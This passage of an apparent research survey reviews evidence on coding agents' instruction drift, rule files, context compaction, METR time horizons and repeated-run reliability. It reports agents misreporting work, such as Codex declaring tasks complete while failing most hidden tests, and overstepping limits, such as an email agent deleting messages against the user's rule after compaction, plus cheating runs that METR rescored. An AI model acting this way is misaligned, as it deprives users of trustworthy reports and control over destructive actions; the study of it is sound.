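Simulated users also notice different faults than people do. The simulated user in SWE-WhatIf reads every tool call and result, while a real user may only skim them. The one in SWE-Together works from text alone, so it can't see that a button is in the wrong place. SWE-WhatIf's simulated user also ignores anything the real user never reacted to in the recording. It may therefore not complain when a new agent makes a kind of mistake that the old one didn't, and a count of corrections would then make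 the new agent look better than it is.

How patient a simulated user is depends largely on how researchers design it. The simulated user in SWE-WhatIf gives up on a request after four agent turns without progress, whoever the original user was. Kim and colleagues had sixteen people review replays of their own sessions, and three said that their simulated selves kept insisting on something they would have let go. Simulated users can also be too cooperative and make agents look more successful than they are, according to earlier studies cited by Raghavendra and colleagues.

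The wording comes closer to that of real users. The 16 participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Five found the messages too formal or too wordy. A language model also rated how similar the simulated replies were to the real ones at the same points in the recordings. SWE-WhatIf's replies averaged 53 out of 100, SWE-Together's 51 and SWE-Interact's 35. The score of 53 is hard to interpret because nobody measured how similar two replies by the same person would be.

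None of these simulated users can fix a problem themselves, as the theatre developer did with the font package. *SWE-Touch* (2026) notes that users in earlier interactive coding benchmarks could influence the work only through messages, and it adds a simulated user who edits the code while the agent is working. But these edits deliberately conflict with the task, so they test how an agent copes with interference. Finding out how often users would rather repair a fault than report it requires records of real sessions.

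## Trials of remedies

Trying a remedy can also help show why an agent failed. If an agent breaks a rule but complies once the user repeats it, the agent was able to follow the rule and had probably lost track of it. If it still doesn't comply, something else is wrong. Compliance is slightly weaker evidence than continued failure, because the repeated rule is more recent and prominent than the original, which could help whatever the cause.

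### Repeating an instruction

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared different times and ways of repeating an instruction. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who tells a friend about school. After every four messages, judge models scored the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54.

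The scaffold sent the model its full role description again, a two-sentence reminder to stay in the role, or a specific instruction that a monitoring model wrote after seeing which symptoms had changed. It sent these messages either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting value.

| Message | Timing | Mean score, first to last | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
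| None | – | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before repeating the instructions had no clear advantage over repeating them on a fixed schedule. It also required more repeats, typically four or five instead of three.

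The benefit was also brief, perhaps because the scaffold removed each message after a single reply. On the fixed schedule, scores barely changed over stretches with a repeat and fell by about five points over stretches without one, though the stretches without one include the steep decline at the start. Even the full description halted the decline without restoring the original score, so losing track of the role may not be the only cause.

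The 87% figure probably overstates the value of specific instructions, because the monitoring model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored and could tailor its instructions to them. The trial also used role-play without tools. Robinette and colleagues' reminders and the goal reminders in *Drift No More?* were likewise tested in conversations, not long tasks with tools.

Some evidence comes from *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), which tested four coding agents on open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the experimenters reminded them of the rule or quoted it, three of the four disclosed their use of AI more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rate reached 77%. Many failures to disclose therefore happened because the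 agent hadn't looked up the rule. But no agent ever obeyed a rule to hand the work over. The samples for that rule were small, but some of these failures occurred even when the prompt quoted it, so they can't be explained by the agent not having seen it.

A second model can also supervise an agent and decide when to intervene. Shen and colleagues tried this on search tasks, where the supervisor intervened about once per task. An untrained supervisor raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks by 1.84 points, and a trained one raised it by 6.66. The supervisor was a stronger model than the agent, so it may have been helping with the task as well as correcting drift.

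Intervening too often can do harm. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that had to intervene at every hand-off lowered the score by 7.14 points and increased the agents' turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points.

### Rule files and enforcement

Users of coding agents often put lasting instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with and without such files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by the agents lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by 23%.

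The agents did follow the instructions, which led them to explore and test more. But each task was a single request, so the trial could not show whether agents keep following a rule through a long session. A file can also be useful without raising the success rate if its purpose is to make the agent work in a certain way.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that agents had followed the rules in 6,541 sets of code changes they made across 268 projects. Agents followed the rules more often than not, but they tended to follow any given rule either consistently or almost never. If an agent almost never follows a rule, that isn't instruction drift, and repeating the rule later in the session may not help. However, these records don't show how far into a session the agent made each change.

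A stricter approach is to stop the agent from continuing until it shows that it has followed the rules. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *ZORO*. A language model first attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. Then, before the agent can mark a step as complete, it must run a command that submits evidence for each strict rule, such as code or a test result. If evidence is missing, the command returns an error that names the unverified rule.

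They tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine substantial coding tasks, and two software engineers judged which rules the agent had followed.

| Version | Rules followed |
|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% |
| Agent also marks steps as complete | 55% |
| Plan also includes the relevant rules | 68% |
| Agent must also submit evidence | 80% |

All four versions had the same rules in AGENTS.md, so the rise to 68% suggests that the agent often had a rule in its context but failed to apply it at the right moment. Requiring evidence helped further, especially with rules about how to work, such as asking before a destructive action. Compliance with these rules rose from 35% to 87%, while compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Such a check could enforce a rule like the theatre developer's ban on new packages before the agent moves on.

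The full system used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding. Each version ran only once on each task, for 36 sessions in total. Ma and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to vague rules that the agent followed literally but not as intended. In a separate study with 12 experienced users, five said that the system increased their mental load.

Rule files can also make the work worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file containing two rules that conflicted on the test tasks. One rule was to do exactly what the task specified. The other was to add idempotency keys, identifiers that prevent a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice. Three agents kept to the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, added the keys, and its score fell from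 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the file's content caused the drop.

Codex passed its own tests, but in 11 of 36 turns it reported the task complete when it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. All 11 turns came from four small projects, and each project ran only once with each file, so the result may not be typical.

A long list of rules can be a problem even if none of them conflict. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites a study by Dente, Satriani and Papotti in which agents broke rules about code structure more often as requirements accumulated. Adding a new rule after every mistake could therefore make the agent less likely to follow the old ones.

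### Dropping or summarising old material

If agents fail because their context is too long, shortening it should help. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of shortening context in SWE-agent. One replaces tool results more than ten steps old with a short placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. Tool results made up about 84% of the text in an average step, so this shortens the context a lot. The other has a model summarise older steps, 21 at a time, and leaves the last ten unchanged.

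The table gives the success rate and cost per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Model | Full history | Old results dropped | Old steps summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
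| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods usually halved the cost, but neither significantly raised any model's success rate, and both significantly lowered the success rate of the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Excess text was therefore probably not the main reason these agents failed. Both methods also kept the original task in the context, so the experiment does not test what happens when an instruction disappears.

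Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the total cost. Runs with Qwen3-Coder and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also 13% to 15% longer with summaries than when the scaffold dropped old results. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. *DeLoop* (2026) cites a related finding that repeated compression makes agents explore the same things again.

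How well dropping results works also depends on its settings. A ten-step window worked well in SWE-agent but badly in another scaffold, OpenHands, which needed a 58-step window to perform as well as it did with summaries.

### Rules lost in compaction

When a summary replaces the whole history, early instructions survive only if the summary includes them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program without access to its code. The first message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93.

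Models differed widely in how many rules their summaries omitted. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Rules stay lost once a summary omits them, but this may not explain all of the rise in omissions over successive summaries. If the models that lost more rules also compacted more often, they would account for more of the later summaries, which would explain part of the rise.

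Compaction had much less effect on task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark when compaction started early. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could reread worked no better than an ordinary summary. Salle and colleagues argue that agents can recover most of what they need from their own files, whereas a user's rule may exist only in the conversation.

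The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions from *SWE-chat*. The summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. They lost only 6% of requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an email agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary omitted the rule and two of the 25 in which the summary included it.

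When the user restated the rule in that message, deletions occurred in 13 sessions instead of 30. The loss of the rule therefore explains much, but not all, of the misbehaviour. The experiment did not test the "continue" message without compaction, so the message itself may have caused some of the deletions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares compacted sessions with uncompacted ones. Agents violated no constraints when they had the full history or a summary that kept the constraints, but they committed violations in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them.

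The obvious remedy is to store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting constraint to a list, and add the list to the context after compaction. The list kept 90% to 95% of constraints, whereas ordinary summaries in their wider tests kept 17% on average. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. But they measured compliance with two-choice questions, where guessing gives 50%, so the method still needs testing on long tasks. As described, the method also never removes anything from the list, so a rule that the user later withdraws would stay on it. The tracker in IntentFlux does delete withdrawn requirements.

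The 17% is much lower than the 81% in real sessions, probably partly because smaller open models wrote most of the summaries. Even when the constraints came from real software issues, no method in the study kept more than 29% of them.

### Starting again with a written task

Users can also abandon a session that has gone wrong and give a fresh agent a full written statement of the task. This removes outdated requests and the agent's earlier mistakes, which stay in the context if the user only repeats the current request. In the experiments with changing requests, restating the final request at the end of a dialogue usually recovered only part of the performance that models had in a fresh context.

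Those fresh contexts contained a perfect statement of the task. In practice, the user has to write that statement and may leave something out. The new agent also has to work out what the old one did, and it inherits any faults in the files.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) provides some related evidence from building new software. In one version, the agent asked a simulated client all its questions first, then wrote the software from a fixed record of the answers. In the other, it could keep asking while it worked. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 49% of 100 tasks when it asked first and 26% when it could keep asking. A second model showed the same pattern. The timing of the questions also differed, so this is not a direct test of restarting.

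### Asking before acting

Asking the user questions addresses a different problem from instruction drift, because it gets the agent information it never had. If the theatre developer asks for a "simpler" page, the agent could ask which columns she still needs. It could not learn this from a reminder of her original request.

Asking more questions does not always help agents. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as agents asked more, partly because irrelevant answers filled the context. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that agents may ask about things the user has already told them. Its method generates programs under different possible answers and compares their behaviour to decide which questions are worth asking.

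Another way to reduce interruptions is to let a second agent answer routine questions. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) used this approach while translating six programs. The working agents raised 125 issues, of which the second agent resolved 96 and passed 29 to the user. The user clarified the task or the way of working 17 times, but corrected agents that had gone off track only six times.

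## Success measured against task length: METR's time horizons

The time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete alone. METR introduced it in 2025 and has since estimated it for more than 30 models.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task length is two hours.

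The suite METR used for most of 2026 contains 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Software scores every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the public data, report that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings or too few successes, so it used an expert's estimate of the time.

Next, METR puts a model in a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, and launches six independent runs of every task in the suite. Each run has a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent scored well by cheating and rescore them if necessary.

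Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. It is the log-logistic curve from the section on mathematical models, which can also take the form

odds of success = (h/t)^β,

where t is again human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness. Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance of success and odds of 4 mean 80%. The formula assumes that every doubling of human time divides the odds by the same factor, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Because related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, METR gives less weight to each task from a large family.

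Because t is human time, the horizon measures task length by how long a person takes, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running for 12 hours doesn't show that an agent has a 12-hour horizon, because a person might be able to do the same task in ten minutes.

METR also doesn't count a series of short jobs as one long task. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its tasks are meant to be single pieces of work that are hard to split, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. By that standard, the theatre developer's session is arguably several short tasks, because the export, the date filter and the PDF are largely separate requests.

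### Recent estimates and how much they move

The table shows selected 50% horizons. The first five come from METR's release of the 228-task suite and predate a March 2026 correction, which METR says lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took it from METR's page in April.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
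|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs, so they indicate how far an estimate might move with a different set of similar tasks. The growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be noise, but the order of models with similar estimates is much less certain. David Rein of METR stressed that the Opus 4.6 measurement in particular is "extremely noisy".

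The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. For the 2026 suite, METR added 73 tasks to the previous 170, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of the late 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but concluded that this explained only a small share of the differences.

Progress also looked faster with the new suite, because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. Across all models since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days with either suite. But the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days with the old suite to 131 with the new one, and for models since 2024 it dropped from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites don't measure quite the same thing.

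### The gap between 50% and 80%

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Someone who needs an 80% success rate would have to choose tasks about a tenth as long.

In the formula above, a tenfold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.6. Each doubling of a task's length then reduces the odds of success by about a third, so the curve is shallow. On this curve, the agent has a 40% chance of success on 24-hour tasks, not far below its chance on tasks half as long, but it also has a 5% chance of failing at a task that takes a person five minutes.

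Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar. He argues that the main problem with these systems is unreliability, which a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address. The Opus 4.6 figures largely support him. How much the objection matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A developer who can see within a minute that an export is wrong may be happy to hand over tasks that fail half the time, but for a change to the payment system, even an 80% success rate would be too low.

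The 80% horizon is also the less certain of the two figures. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that the curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit an agent's results on short and long tasks separately. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, which it used to fail nearly always, the curve has to become shallower to fit the new successes. This can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything.

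That complicates comparisons between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported first estimates of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models, and the article concluded that Opus 4.5 was mainly better at longer tasks. That may be right, but a shallower curve could also have hidden some improvement on short tasks. Moss's analysis of the spread in difficulty suggests that METR's 80% horizons may also be far too long.

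METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes it harder to measure how long people take on them. The estimate would also be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. If one task in 100 had a faulty scoring program, for example, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%. Extending the existing curve is no substitute, because curves that fit the data about equally well give very different 99% horizons.

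METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way, because the 50% and 80% horizons have had very similar trends. If that is right, a low success threshold affects the length of the measured horizon more than how fast it grows. With a tenfold gap between the two horizons, and both doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would reach 12 hours a little over a year after the 50% horizon did. But Marcus is right that there are no data at 95% or 99% success, and an agent could keep failing at a small share of easy tasks while its 50% horizon grew.

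### Half of the tasks or half of the attempts

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent always solves the same half of the tasks, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's repeated runs show a mix of the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks were close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon, which METR estimated at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes.

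If the agent has an even chance on each task in the mixed third, it succeeds on half of all attempts and succeeds four times in a row on 35% of the tasks. If it had an even chance on every task, it would succeed four times in a row on only 6%. The 50% horizon therefore makes the agent look less consistent than it is.

This answers part of Marcus's objection, but it helps a user only if she can tell which kind of task she has. Trying again may work on a task from the mixed third, but it wastes time on one the agent never solves, where she has to help the agent or do the work herself. The agent may still fail on a task it solved in all six runs, because an agent with an 89% chance of success on each run would succeed in all six about half the time.

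Zhao showed that because of this mix, METR's shallow curves don't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that an agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, it had few tasks left that were hard enough. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which, as Lee points out, made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. The interval for its horizon therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it.

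Only 31 of the 228 tasks are at least eight hours long. METR had timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Once an agent's horizon reaches this range, a few tasks determine the result, so a mistake about how long they would take a person changes it directly. The results also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. For example, the March correction to a curve-fitting setting changed recent models' horizons more than earlier models'.

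In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Some commentators said the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied that this was true only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He was right about the tasks, since the model could still fail many of them some of the time. But METR derives its 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, so a shortage of hard tasks makes both less certain.

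### The update of November 2026

METR responded with harder tests, using much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

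A working week is roughly 40 hours, which falls within the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the older suite could hardly have shown whether the newer model was better. The longer tasks allow that comparison only if their human completion times are right. METR relied on estimates for most of the long tasks in the older suite, and timing several people for a week each would be expensive.

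Models did much worse on the open-ended tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs by human researchers would have passed. Still, the pattern could plausibly come from how companies train models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this is much easier when a program can check the answer. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because the success of that choice is ill-defined or takes a long time to appear. If training explains the pattern, a one-week horizon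 on automatically scored tasks is weak evidence that a model can do a week of work that depends on judgment.

### Reanalyses of the estimates

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228-task suite with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. They estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI models had solved it and from the usual difficulty of tasks of its length. They then replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve for how difficulty changes with human time.

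Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

On tasks not used for fitting, the flexible curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures, although for most individual models the difference could be due to chance. The curves differed most for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes, and nearly coincided for the strongest models. The flat stretch therefore affects the interpretation of past progress more than it affects recent horizons.

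Nguyen and Fithian also found that the models' ability scores, after rescaling, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart ranks the models well even where its times are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may again rise unusually slowly or quickly among tasks longer than those in the suite. If it does, a doubling from one week to two could represent a much smaller or larger improvement than a doubling from one hour to two.

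Other analyses also suggest that the choice of curve matters little for comparing models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* argued that many curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still give an exponential trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a constant-hazard curve like Ord's. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons. The paper treats METR's curve as a convenient description of the results, not an account of how an agent's reasoning breaks down.

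Forecasts are much less reliable. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four models of progress to the data. They fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. A doubling time is therefore a reasonable summary of past progress, but the data cannot show whether growth will continue at that rate.

### Are the tasks like real work?

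Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic. He bases much of this argument on a list in METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment about what counts as a good result. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, it seldom has to ration a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

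The last difference matters particularly for long tasks. An agent that can undo a bad edit and rerun the tests can make many errors and still succeed. The same error rate would do far more damage if one wrong command deleted customers' bookings.

METR accepts most of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and in its original paper it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using an automatic score. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. It compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. The project's own developers would usually be faster, and may need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

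Witkin also criticises the human timings, which he says come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If the people METR timed were slower than typical professionals by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. A bias that differs between short and long tasks would also distort the doubling time.

METR points out that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. In a reply on the news site Transformer, Witkin argued that these comparisons share the faults of the original measurements, since many of the task lengths are annotators' guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. The agreement between fields is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent measurements would be.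 Evidence from ordinary work avoids some of these problems and suggests shorter horizons. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, and Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too high.

METR's tests have no user, which is their main limitation for estimating how often users have to correct an agent. The agent receives complete instructions at the start, and nobody changes them, adds to them or objects to the work. Many real requests are less complete. In SWE-Interact, the strongest agents solved far fewer tasks when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually.

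Testing without a user can also make an agent look worse than it would be in practice. If the theatre developer's agent built the export correctly except for the date format, METR would probably record a failure, even though she could fix the problem with one message.

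## Repeated runs, and how long tasks compare with short benchmarks

METR's repeated runs showed that an average success rate can hide large differences in how consistently an agent completes each task. Most published scores are such averages, and many come from short tasks.

### Customer-service tasks, 2024 to 2026

The standard example is still τ-bench, where GPT-4o in 2024 completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% in all eight attempts. Yao and colleagues kept the simulated customer's instructions and the agent's database the same each time a task was repeated, so runs differed only in what the agent and the model playing the customer wrote. A run succeeded if the database ended in the one correct state and the agent had told the customer everything necessary.

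Single-attempt scores have risen a lot since then. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ-bench for Japanese and also tested current models on the English original. In English, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 81% of the retail tasks, 87% of the airline tasks and 85% of the telecom tasks, which were added later.

Errors in the benchmark cause some of the remaining failures. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions don't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent can pick the expected one only by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 28% of runs on the six airline tasks that Yano's team later repaired, and in 95% of runs on 41 that needed no repair. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has also released corrections to many of the original tasks.

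Luck of this kind lowers pass^k much more than pass@1. With two cards to choose from, a perfect agent would succeed in half of its runs but get eight right in a row only 0.4% of the time. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo but checked only those with low success rates, so they might have missed one with even odds. Invalid tasks cannot explain GPT-4o's inconsistency, though. If 10% of the tasks were impossible to pass eight times in a row, it would still score only about 28% on the others.

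Yano and colleagues also found a scoring flaw. The benchmark's software treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults, and left a run out of the average if they persisted after several retries. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93% on the airline tasks under this rule, but 29% when the researchers counted such runs as failures. The strongest models' scores changed little.

Newer tests in the same style are much harder. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent works for a bank and has to find the rules, and some of its tools, in about 700 documents. The best agent, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on one attempt, and no agent completed more than 13.4% four times in a row. Finding the documents was only part of the problem, because the best score was 39.7% even when the agents received the right ones at the start. By May 2026 the best score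 without that help had reached 37.4%, according to Barres's *news* page.

### Twenty attempts at every task

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of consistency. Each model attempted 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. The simulated user has a fixed goal and gives further details when the agent asks. A program then checks that the agent made the right changes to the records and no others.

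| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

An agent with a 97% chance of success on every task would complete only 54% of them twenty times in a row. Claude Opus 5 comes close to that 54% with a much lower average success rate, so its tasks must divide sharply into those it nearly always completes and those it often fails. Qwen3.8-27B is much more erratic. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its results were mixed on 78%.

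Opus 5 is therefore nine points ahead of Kimi-K3 on one attempt but 30 points ahead on 20 attempts. The two models may be almost equally useful to a developer who can check the result and try again, but they are very different for a company that lets an agent change customers' records unsupervised.

In most failed runs, the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed look-up or an unmet condition, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. Li and colleagues put 80% of failures in this category on average, and 96% of Opus 5's failures. They classified each failed run by its most prominent pattern, so other mistakes may also have contributed.

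Requiring success on every repeated attempt can also change which model comes first, or widen the gap between models. On CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 scored 68% on one attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, but when models had to succeed three times in a row, GPT-5.2 scored 53% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58%. In *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 5.3 percentage points more bugs than Opus 4.5 on average, and 11.9 points more when only bugs fixed on all five attempts counted.

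Arithmetic alone can make a gain in pass^k larger than the gain in pass@1. If an agent's success rate on one task rises from 90% to 100%, its pass@1 rises by 10 points, but its pass^5 rises by 41. Improving an agent on tasks it already usually completes therefore raises its reliability much more than its pass@1.

### From five-minute tasks to two-hour tasks

All of these tests use fairly short tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal and colleagues compared tasks of different lengths in software, web research and document processing. They sorted 396 tasks into four groups by the estimated time a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and over two hours. Each group has 33 tasks from each subject. Ten open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3, attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

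They measured partial credit as well as full success. Each task has three to six parts with weights that add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the parts the agent completes. In one task, the agent has to fix code that queries a database too often. It gets 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for the fix, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The table shows average partial credit in the simpler scaffold.

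| Subject | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

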